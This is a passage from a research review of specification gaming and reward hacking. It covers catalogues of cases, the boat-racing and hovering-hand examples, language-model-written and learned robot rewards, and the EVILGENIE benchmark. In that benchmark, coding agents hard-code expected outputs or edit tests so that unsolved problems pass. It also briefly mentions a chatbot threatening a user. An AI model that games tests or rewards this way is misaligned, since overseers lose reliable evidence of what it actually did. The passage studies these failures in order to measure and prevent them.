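Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a running list of specification gaming examples. It had 30 entries in April 2018 and, as she and her colleagues reported, about 60 two years later. The examples come from earlier lists, including Lehman's, and from a public submission form. An example qualifies if the system satisfied the stated objective without solving the problem its designer had in mind. Krakovna looks for clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely suboptimal.

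Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, extended Lehman's project to the rest of machine learning with 26 anecdotes. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the others come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The collection concentrates on behaviour that surprised researchers who were trying to do something else, and mostly excludes staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. It also includes successes, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

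These collections aren't independent. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on the first and the third, and Krakovna co-authored the third. Six of its 26 anecdotes are also on Krakovna's list, so adding up the catalogues' entries would count some stories more than once.

### Counting the entries on Krakovna's list

A copy of the list on GitHub, under the heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries dated up to 2023. We can sort them by what the system gamed. An entry is a failure of the environment if the system exploited a bug or omission in the simulator or game, exploited a quirk of the hardware, used leaked information, or escaped an intended restriction. We can sort the remaining entries by whether a program, a fitted network or a person's judgement produced the score.

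| Target | Entries | Dated before 2017 | Dated 2017 or later | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic objective | 29 | 13 | 16 | Pausing Tetris forever to avoid losing |
| Learned objective | 8 | 0 | 8 | Moving a robot arm oddly so that a classifier sees success |
| Human evaluator | 1 | 0 | 1 | Hovering a hand in front of an object |
| Environment | 27 | 13 | 14 | Gaining speed by sinking into a simulated floor |
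| None of these | 4 | 0 | 4 | A chatbot threatening a user |

The last row holds language-model entries whose stated objective was to predict or resemble text, or to help scientists write papers. These entries describe bad behaviour, but it's hard to say what the model gamed.

About eight entries could move between the symbolic and environment rows. For example, a program-repair system deleted the file that held the correct output and then output nothing, which exploits both the comparison and the system's ability to delete the file. If four entries can move each way, the symbolic count could range from 25 to 33.

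The eight entries in the learned row are weaker evidence than they appear. Four are Atari agents from experiments by Christiano and Ibarz, and the hovering hand also comes from Christiano's project. Another is a language model that wrote negative text because a code change flipped the sign of its reward, so the reward network itself may have worked as intended. In another, models trained on human feedback more often said they would pursue power, which doesn't establish that they exploited an error in a reward model.

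The table has more than three times as many symbolic objectives as learned ones, at least partly because of the kinds of systems people were building. None of the 26 entries dated before 2017 involves a learned objective or a human evaluator, because most early systems used hand-written scores. From 2017 onwards, there are 16 symbolic entries and nine in the learned and human rows combined.

### Flawed rewards and leaky environments

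The environment row is almost as large as the symbolic one, so comparing only objectives leaves out many of the failures. Dharna and colleagues make a similar division. In their first category, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it through behaviour that follows the scoring rules but defeats their purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. The usual fix is to change the reward in the first case and the environment in the second.

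Both kinds of flaw occurred in a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, where a team of agents fights an enemy army. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate, so this flawed reward led the agents to wait for the shields to recover and then attack again instead of finishing the enemy off. In earlier experiments without this shaping reward, the agents learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly good, then took over and won fights for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify it as a flaw in the environment. They note that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for handing over control.

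A case's category partly depends on which repair someone chose. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it across an endless plain. The researchers added both boundaries to the plain and a penalty for going too far, so the case fits either category. Under Skalse's definition, whether a reward is hackable depends on the environment, so changing either the reward or the environment can remove the same hack.

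The environment can also be a neural network. In one experiment, an agent learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a network that had learned to predict the game's next frame. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or extinguished fireballs as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. The score depended only on survival, but the network that predicted the consequences of each move made wrong predictions outside its training data. This failure resembles that of a learned reward more than a bug in a physics engine, although the environment row includes it alongside such bugs.

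Another case from the 2026 collection combines the two forms of objective. Motif, a system for playing the dungeon game NetHack, used a reward model built from a language model's judgments of what counts as progress. On one task, the agent also had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and a program checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent passed this check 40% of the time, which was unprecedented. It did so by killing and eating a yellow mold on the first level. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster's symbol keeps changing at random, and eventually a neighbouring monster was shown with the Oracle's symbol. The flaw was in the hand-written check, but earlier methods had never found it. The researchers suspected that the learned reward improved exploration enough for the agent to find it.

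### The boat

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI's researchers included in an internal benchmark of racing games. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced, so they trained the agent to maximize it.

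The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

This is a missing term, as defined earlier for reward programs, because the score has no term for finishing. The omission does little harm when people play, because someone trying to win the race hits targets along the way. Training broke this correlation by moving the agent towards states that human players had no reason to visit. The points, which Krakovna and colleagues describe as a shaping reward, were the game's own score. Its designers wrote it for people who already knew that the aim was to race.

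The behaviour depends on the targets reappearing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course has 60 targets and the lagoon yields three every five seconds. After 100 seconds of circling, the agent has hit as many targets as the whole course contains, and it can keep scoring. If targets never reappeared, the lagoon would yield only three in total, and the agent would have to leave to score more. Dharna and colleagues think a different layout would probably have prevented the behaviour. A programmer who read only the scoring rule could therefore have missed the problem.

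The agent's score was also misleading, because 20% above human players looks like success, while the failure is obvious within seconds on video. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from circling. In the same post, it also warned that a reward inferred by a neural network might have unnatural regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

### The hand

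Six months later, OpenAI described a failure of human feedback itself, from Christiano's project on learning rewards from people's comparisons. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the people comparing its attempts saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand seemed to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

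This can happen if, early in training, the hand accidentally passes in front of the object, which looks much like a grasp in a flat image. People prefer that clip to one where the hand is far away, so the reward network learns to score such images highly, and training makes them more common. Dharna and colleagues describe the agent as deceptively shaping what the person sees, but the process only requires that people prefer clips with a hovering hand, not that the agent has any representation of the person.

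The reward network may have predicted the human choices perfectly. The choices themselves were wrong because the image didn't contain enough information about depth. In the earlier example of strokes and crumbs, a single well-chosen label would have corrected the reward. With the hand, more comparisons from the same viewpoint would probably have repeated the mistake, so the designers had to change what the people could see.

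The camera angle would not have affected a program that read the positions of the fingers and the object from the simulator. But exact positions did not prevent the flipped-brick failure, because the program measured the wrong point. Neither the account of the boat nor that of the hand includes a curve of true performance during training, so we cannot tell from them how quickly each failure developed.

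### When the evaluator is another model

Krakovna's list has few learned objectives, and the 2026 collection adds some. Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a GPT language model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story it was given to continue to a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggested that a weak sentiment predictor would predict positive sentiment more confidently for weddings than for other happy events. The tests used only prompts from a fiction dataset.

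Rainbow Teaming used an evolutionary search to find prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier mistook safe answers for unsafe ones, and these useless prompts filled the archive. The team replaced the score with a judge that compared answers, which proved more resilient. In ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, the generator added comments that listed the skills a puzzle supposedly needed, and the language model that labelled the puzzles copied them. The researchers then stopped showing the comments to the labelling model.

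Dharna and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models "supercharge" the older failures, but the six selected anecdotes in that part of the paper can't show that hacking has become more common or worse. Three involve a learned evaluator, two involve a programmed check, and one is about a model that noticed it was being tested, which isn't a hack. One of the six is evidence against their conclusion. An agent pretrained on a broad range of Minecraft videos learned to use a menu glitch to trigger the reward for crafting an item without making it. An agent pretrained specifically on the first few minutes of play did not, perhaps because it already had a strong tendency to craft things properly.

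### Coding agents with a known number of attempts

Unlike an anecdote, a benchmark can show how many times a system could have cheated and didn't. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that contained the problem, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could read or edit any of these files. The tests are a symbolic objective, although the experiment measured how finished models behave and did not train them on the tests.

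Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Any pair of numbers with a certain property was a correct answer to one problem, but for one input the test accepted only one arbitrary pair out of a vast number of valid ones. Gabor and colleagues called these nine problems ambiguous and reported them separately.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
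|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests, 145 unambiguous problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial solution by heuristic, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

Clear reward hacking was rare on the unambiguous problems, with one case for Codex, three for Claude Code and one for Gemini. Gabor and colleagues counted heuristic solutions separately, as misaligned behaviour, because an incomplete program may be an honest best effort. One of these programs solved small inputs correctly and printed 0 for all large ones. Counting heuristic solutions as hacks would raise Claude Code's rate from about 2% to about 23%.

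The ambiguous problems suggest that false negatives in a symbolic objective can lead to false positives. When a test rejects correct solutions, an agent can do little to pass except hard-code the expected output, and the test then accepts a program that doesn't solve the problem. There are only nine such problems, so each accounts for 11 percentage points, but the gap between the two sets is large for all three agents.

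Gabor and colleagues also ran several models in a common framework and found no significant overall trend over time, though newer versions of Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less than older ones. Because the set of problems was fixed, the newer versions may hack less in general, or they may only have become able to solve these problems and would still hack on harder ones. All of the models tested are more than a year old. The benchmark was designed to make cheating easy, so its rates don't carry over to ordinary programming work. It also has no matching set of tasks scored by a learned objective.

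### What the catalogues cannot show

A single well-documented case shows that a failure can happen. We can't calculate how often each kind of objective fails, because the catalogues don't record how many systems of each kind people trained. If the 29 symbolic entries came from 10,000 projects with hand-written rewards, and the eight learned ones from 500 projects with reward models, the learned objectives would have failed more than five times as often. These totals are invented, and different ones could reverse the result.

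The catalogues are also biased towards striking stories. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat surprising behaviour as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave it out of the paper. The recorded cases are the ones people enjoyed retelling at conferences. A reward that made a robot slightly clumsy would not have been included in their collection, and Krakovna's rule excludes solutions that are only suboptimal. The slow decline in gold scores that Gao measured might not qualify for either list until the outputs became absurd. The catalogues are therefore a poor test of whether one kind of objective fails more gradually than the other.

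Some failures are also easier to explain than others. Krakovna's format records the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. The boat's misspecified goal can be stated briefly as hitting the blocks along the track. For the four Atari reward models, the corresponding entry in *Goal Misgeneralisation* states only that the agent maximized the output of a learned reward model. This is true of every agent trained that way, including those that worked, so it doesn't identify what the network got wrong. A reader can learn from the boat entry which part of the score to distrust, but would have to probe the network to learn the same about Private Eye.

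A more serious gap is that the catalogues are likely to undercount failures in which the agent's behaviour looks right to people. Someone noticed that the hand was hovering, presumably because the illusion was imperfect or because they looked from another angle, but a policy that fooled every evaluator would have been recorded as a success.

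## Robot rewards written by hand, written by language models and learned from video

Catalogues record the failures that people happened to notice. Researchers can also look for faults by checking published reward functions, as Knox and colleagues did for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They wrote eight sanity checks, applied them to reward functions from reinforcement-learning papers in leading venues, and found flaws in nearly all of them.

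One check is to calculate how often a car could crash and still score higher than a parked car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a collision. A car that crashes every 200 km earns 200 − 100 = 100 points over that distance, while a parked car earns 0. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car covers more than 100 km per crash, a standard that any human driver would easily beat. The programmer probably thought of 100 as a large penalty. This fault matters even in states the programmer foresaw, and because the reward is written as code, anyone can find it with arithmetic. Other checks look for missing terms, loopholes an agent could learn, and shaping terms that change which policy is best.

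Trial and error is also a warning sign in Knox's checks. Most people write rewards this way, by training a policy, watching it, editing the reward and training again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) showed in experiments that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. They keep whichever version gives the best policy under, say, one discount factor and one learning rate. Another algorithm explores differently and reaches states where nobody has tested the reward, so a version the designers rejected might have worked better with that algorithm.

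The researchers also watched practitioners design rewards for a small grid world and again found overfitting. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different places. Practitioners tended to score each situation by how good it seemed on its own, although training maximizes the sum over time. A designer might give 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. Each number looks reasonable, but together they can favor an agent that stays beside the water and never eats. That agent earns nearly 0.5 per step, while one that walks back and forth earns only 0.375 if it is thirsty for half its steps, hungry but not thirsty for a quarter, and neither for a quarter.

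### Reward code from a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues automated this trial and error in *Eureka* (2023). Their system gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward programs. The system trained a policy on each program and kept the program whose policy did the task best. It then showed GPT-4 how the value of each component of that reward had changed during training and asked for improved versions. GPT-4's rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Language models have become much better at writing code since then.

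*GRACE* notes that Eureka needs the true reward to evaluate its candidate rewards. Eureka also selects them with one training setup, so Booth's concern about overfitting presumably applies here too. Text2Reward, from the same period, wrote reward code from a task description and a compact representation of the environment.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong when a language model writes the reward in one attempt. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment rewards only finishing, so Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote extra rewards for progress. In another condition, the model could revise its code up to three times after short training runs. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for four of the tasks.

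| Task | No extra reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Two faults recurred in the one-attempt programs. The first is *reward flooding*, where small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program for DoorKey gave 0.02 for each step forward. If an episode lasts 500 steps and finishing earns 1, walking forward the whole time earns 10. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The agents in the flipped-brick and racing-boat examples similarly earned points by repeating an intermediate step.

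The second fault is misreading the interface. Some programs assigned the wrong meaning to an action number, or read a field that the environment doesn't document. Such a program may look sensible to a reader, because the mistake is in what a number refers to.

On DoorKey, the one-attempt success rates averaged 58.3% across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points. That is nearly the largest possible for ten rates with that average, so most runs must have ended near 0% or 100%. Wang and colleagues estimated that 96% of the variation came from which program the model wrote rather than from chance in training, but the interval around this estimate extends down to 66%.

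The revision process flags a program when the average reward is high but the success rate is below 20%. This tests directly for reward hacking, but it works only because the environment reports true success. It also raises false alarms. In a small experiment with three runs per condition, removing this warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

Much of the benefit of revision seems to come from telling the model about common faults. On KeyCorridor, success was 11.5% when the model received only the training results. Adding a fixed list of common faults raised it to 70.7%, and adding specific diagnoses raised it to 86.7%, though the difference between the list and the diagnoses was not statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues gave the same list and a complete description of the interface to models that had only one attempt, revision no longer had a significant advantage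 in any of six comparisons (three language models on two tasks) after correction for multiple tests. Automatic code checks also found no invalid actions or undocumented fields in the one-attempt programs. The models had therefore misread the interfaces largely because their instructions were incomplete.

Success rates can hide a robot's failure to follow instructions. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it gently to a target. When trained with a reward from Eureka, it threw the package there. The success test checks only where the package ends up, and Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, such as success rates and average reward components, that don't distinguish throwing from pushing.

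Their system, the Reward Design Agent, adds video to the loop. A *vision-language model*, a network that takes both images and text as input, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs. The system trains a policy on each program and records the policy's behavior on video. The model uses the recordings to score each subtask between 0 and 1 and writes an explanation of what went wrong. The system keeps the program with the highest average score, and the model revises both that program and the list of subtasks for the next round.

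Lee and colleagues compared their Reward Design Agent with Eureka, using the same language model, instructions and computing budget for both. Both did well on twelve tabletop tasks. On four humanoid tasks, they had similar success rates, but the Reward Design Agent's policies followed the instructions more closely.

GPT-4.1 judged how closely policies followed the instructions, while the agent selected its programs with GPT-5, a model from the same company. If the two models make the same mistakes when evaluating video, part of the measured improvement could be illusory. The optimization pressure on the video judge is weak, however, because the agent tried at most 40 programs per humanoid run. A policy trained directly against the judge would have thousands of episodes to find the judge's errors.

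### Programs fitted to demonstrations

A language model can also write a reward program without any description of the task. *GRACE* gives it states from expert demonstrations and from an agent that acts at random, and prompts it to write a Python function that scores the expert states higher. It then gives the model the states that the function got wrong, with their scores, and prompts it to correct the function. An evolutionary search keeps the best versions. For simulated robots, the system also trains a policy on the current program and adds the policy's trajectories to the negative examples, so that they include some of the states that optimization reaches.

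The neural baseline was GAIL, or generative adversarial imitation learning. GAIL trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that the network takes for the expert's. The two methods competed on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions in words. GRACE used 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. These are some of the success rates, next to those of an agent trained on the true reward:

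| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Both methods trained their agents with the same algorithm, network design and settings, so the rewards explain the gap. But the rewards differed in input as well as form. GRACE's program reads a grid of numbers that encode each cell's contents, while GAIL's reward model, a small vision-language model, has to infer those contents from an image. The language model that wrote GRACE's program had also learned a great deal about keys, doors and grid worlds before it received any demonstrations.

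GAIL had the highest average return on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with many state variables. It scored 6,521, compared with 5,809 and 5,921 for programs written by two language models. The researchers suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. They also acknowledge that their method scales poorly to pixels, where rules for extracting features are often brittle or impossible to write.

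GRACE's programs reached perfect accuracy on held-out BabyAI trajectories, scoring every expert state above every negative state. This is a weak test of distribution shift, because the held-out trajectories came from the same expert and the same random agent as the training ones, and a policy trained on the program will do things that neither of them does. Agents trained on the program for the matching door succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward, despite its perfect accuracy. In the task with two doors, an early program correctly identified good states but gave so little guidance that the agent got stuck.

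The test on phone apps may be even easier. The positive examples were recordings of people using the Clock app, and the negative examples came from other apps, such as Calculator. A program could tell most of them apart by checking which app is open.

*Beyond Pixels* tries to avoid the problem with pixels by splitting the reward computation between trained vision networks and a symbolic formula. In its system, FLORA, the networks track points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions, and the formula turns these movements into a measure of progress. From five demonstrations, a language model writes the formula's structure and a numerical search chooses its thresholds and weights. In the notation $r = f(O(s))$, $O$ relies on learned networks and $f$ is symbolic.

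On a real robot arm, FLORA fitted a reward for opening one box, which was then reused to train policies for two boxes of different colours, textures and sizes. After half an hour of training, the robot opened the new boxes in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts. With ReWiND, a neural reward that scores video, it failed every time. After a camera shift of nearly 45 degrees, the scores were 15 and 2 out of 20. This comparison has the same limitation as the one between GRACE and GAIL, because the two rewards receive different inputs, tracked points for FLORA's formula and images for ReWiND.

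In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers removed that difference by replacing the formula with a transformer, a type of neural network, trained on the same motion features with the same fitting objective. They then tested how well each reward ranked successful, partly successful and random trajectories in simulation. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the simulator's ranking.

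| Reward on top of the motion features | Familiar positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic formula | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Transformer | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The formula ranked trajectories better than the transformer in both conditions, but its lead was 0.20 on familiar positions and only 0.05 on shifted ones. These results only modestly support the paper's claim that the formula is the decisive reason FLORA copes with shift. The transformer was also slightly better at tracking progress within successful trajectories, especially after the shift. It was weak at recognizing failures, which the demonstrations didn't contain.

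Narrow data can also make a symbolic formula fail. In a lever-pulling task, the ranking score on shifted positions was 0.92 when the demonstrations covered the full range of starting positions. It fell to 0.71 with half the range and to 0.17 with an eighth. The score on familiar positions stayed at about 0.9 throughout, so the problem would not have shown up in a test without a shift. The earlier example of paintbrushes and modelling clay had the same weakness.

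FLORA's reward is potential-based, so the shaping does not change which policies are optimal under the original success signal. *Beyond Pixels* states that this eliminates reward hacking by construction, but on the real robot the success signal comes from a classifier, and a policy could still exploit failures that the classifier mistakes for successes. The progress measure can also slow learning. If a peg jams, the robot must pull it back before trying again, and the formula penalizes that backward movement.

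### Rewards learned from video

Large vision-language models can score a video of a robot directly, given an instruction such as "pull the drawer out". Researchers need examples of failure to train one to do this, but most collections of robot videos show successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made examples of failure from successful videos by changing the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the task was done. A language model checked the results, and the final training set had 45,072 examples, each with a progress score from 1 to 5.

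The version of RoboReward with 8 billion parameters had an average error of 0.665 points on 2,831 test examples that people had verified. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, had 0.906. Without the artificial failures, the error of a smaller version of RoboReward rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Accuracy also varied across robots, and the larger version's error was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot.

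The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using the same learning algorithm with three sources of reward. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

There were so few attempts that the gap between human judgement and RoboReward could be due to chance, even on the monkey task, where it was 15 successes to 10. The gap between the two models on that task is less likely to be due to chance.

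More accurate reward models also produced better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. This seems to conflict with Tien and colleagues' finding that held-out accuracy predicted policy quality poorly. The results may differ because the RoboReward experiment covered a wider range of reward models. It included models from different stages of training and one not trained for the task, while some of Tien's comparisons were between models that were all more than 98% accurate. Held-out accuracy may be useful for identifying bad reward models but much less useful for choosing between good ones.

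RoboReward also did badly in another team's tests. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), it served as a baseline, and policies trained with its rewards solved none of four simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. The change to simulated video may be responsible, since RoboReward learned from recordings of real robots, but this is only a guess because the tasks and the learning algorithm also differed.

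### False positives and changed wording

Gumbsch and colleagues focused mainly on false positives. They used an ordinary vision-language model to check whether a simulated robot had put a nut onto a peg, and trained a policy on its outputs. The model often gave a false positive as soon as the robot picked up the nut. During training, the predicted reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero.

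Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. It cuts a few demonstrations into clips that end at different moments and labels each one as finished or unfinished. A second model reads the mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which Demo2Reward keeps if it improves this score:

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Under the formula, lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising the true positive rate by 100 points. In a task where the robot moves a can, the original instruction had a false positive rate of 26.1% and a true positive rate of 100%. The new instruction had rates of 0% and 68.8%, so the score rose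 from 0.749 to 1.007 even though the model now missed almost a third of the successes.

This trade-off makes sense when a policy will train on the answers. A missed success slows learning by withholding a reward, but a false positive rewards the wrong behavior. Policies trained with the new instructions did better in simulation. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, a policy trained with them did about as well as one trained on a hand-written success test.

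The 0% false positive rate may not hold for new demonstrations, because it was measured on the same ones the method used to choose the instruction. The failed demonstrations were all unfinished attempts at the correct task, and none showed a robot doing the wrong thing, such as moving a different can. One of the new instructions described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model misidentified its color in the image. An instruction like that may stop working with a different camera or model.

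Rewording an instruction can change the reward a lot even when the meaning stays the same. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that is supposed to put a radish in a pink bowl. A reward model gave the same video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

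The RoboRMBench benchmark has 2,390 robot videos and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. Three language models checked the paraphrases and rejected any that changed the meaning. The main measure is the share of videos that a reward model scores as a failure (1 or 2) under one wording and a success (4 or 5) under another. The hardest paraphrases turned a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse.

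| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action to result, or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent. RoboReward did well, but it had an advantage because the benchmark reuses test videos from the RoboReward project. The general-purpose models in the table are no longer the newest.

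In one test, each model picked the best of 20 videos of a task, and models that contradicted themselves more often made worse choices. The experiment did not train any policies, but Jeung and colleagues argue that inconsistent scores would give a learner conflicting signals. That would happen if the wording varied during training. If the instruction stays fixed, the policy gets a consistent reward, but the reward's quality depends on an arbitrary choice of words. A language model that writes reward code may also be sensitive to wording, but once the code is written, paraphrasing the instruction no longer changes the scores.

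### The wrong drawer

A learned reward can improve a policy while causing a new kind of failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One set of training runs used Robometer, a reward model that takes video as input, and another used the simulator's measure of whether the task was complete. Both sets used the same task, starting policy and optimizer. The researchers counted successes and *wrong-object failures*, in which the arm left the middle drawer shut and opened the upper one further.

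| | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change with RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Change with simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Robometer looked satisfactory by both the success rate and the usual check on the reward model, which measures how often the model scores a random success above a random failure. Robometer did this 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-object failure, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was still high because only about 17% of the failures were of this kind, and Robometer scored successes above the other failures about 91% of the time (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

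The formula behind DPO also explains why successes and wrong-object failures both became more frequent. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, ideal training multiplies the probability of a trajectory with reward $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. When optimization is weak (large $\beta$), an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average for all trajectories. Robometer's rewards averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18.

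We can check the size of the effect by assuming that every trajectory earns its group's average reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the weight of successes by $e^{1.28} = 3.6$, of wrong-object failures by $e^{1.22} = 3.4$, and of other failures by $e^{0.36} = 1.4$. After rescaling so that the shares sum to 1, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The measured results were 27% and 25%. We chose $\beta$ to fit these results, but any value that makes successes grow also makes wrong-object failures grow at first. This happens because Robometer gives the wrong drawer a higher average reward than doing nothing useful, even though it gives the right drawer a higher one still.

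This explanation can be used to predict failures before training. Luo and colleagues tested it with a robot that had to stack a red cube on a block, next to a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target. The prediction therefore depended on which of these two outcomes received the higher reward. In one of three arrangements, stacking the decoy scored higher, and training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they fell from 18% to 0%. Across nine studies, the rule correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and the researchers made seven of these predictions before training.

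The problem also appeared on a real robot, where the researchers tested policies trained in simulation, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures occurred in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure and 8.3% before training.

In a restricted version of the drawer task, stronger optimization made wrong-object failures dominant and lowered the success rate. This resembles the decline that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. The drawer results show that harm can begin while the true success rate is still rising.

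The simulator also made it possible to correct the reward. After each attempt, a program returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and rendered the video again. Robometer then scored a video in which the upper drawer never moved. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers and so earned nothing. Hand-written predicates often produce false negatives of this kind.

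### What each comparison holds fixed

Several of these experiments hold the task and the optimizer fixed but compare rewards of the same form. The Reward Design Agent and Eureka both write rewards as programs, RoboReward and Gemini are both networks, and Wang and colleagues compared programs with other programs. Three experiments compare a program with a network more directly.

| Comparison | Policy training | Other differences between the rewards |
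|---|---|---|
| *GRACE*: program and GAIL's network, on BabyAI | Same tasks, algorithm and settings | Grid of numbers or image; 8 or 2,000 demonstrations; prior knowledge of the language model |
| Luo and colleagues: simulator's measure and Robometer | Same task, starting policy and optimizer | Exact positions or video; written by hand or learned from data |
| *Beyond Pixels*: formula and transformer | None for the transformer version | Prior knowledge of the language model that wrote the formula |

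In the first two experiments, the program had better information about the scene. Robometer might have scored the drawers correctly if it had received their positions as numbers, and a program that had to locate the drawers in an image might have confused them. The third experiment gives both rewards the same inputs and demonstrations, but it measures only how they rank existing trajectories. A better test would use the same motion features, train policies against the formula and the transformer until each reward stops improving, and measure true success in the simulator during training.

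## Rule-based checkers and model judges in language-model training

In language-model training, a program and a model judge can both compare a response with the same answer key, so researchers can train a separate policy with each and measure how often its answers are actually correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

### How a checker trains a model

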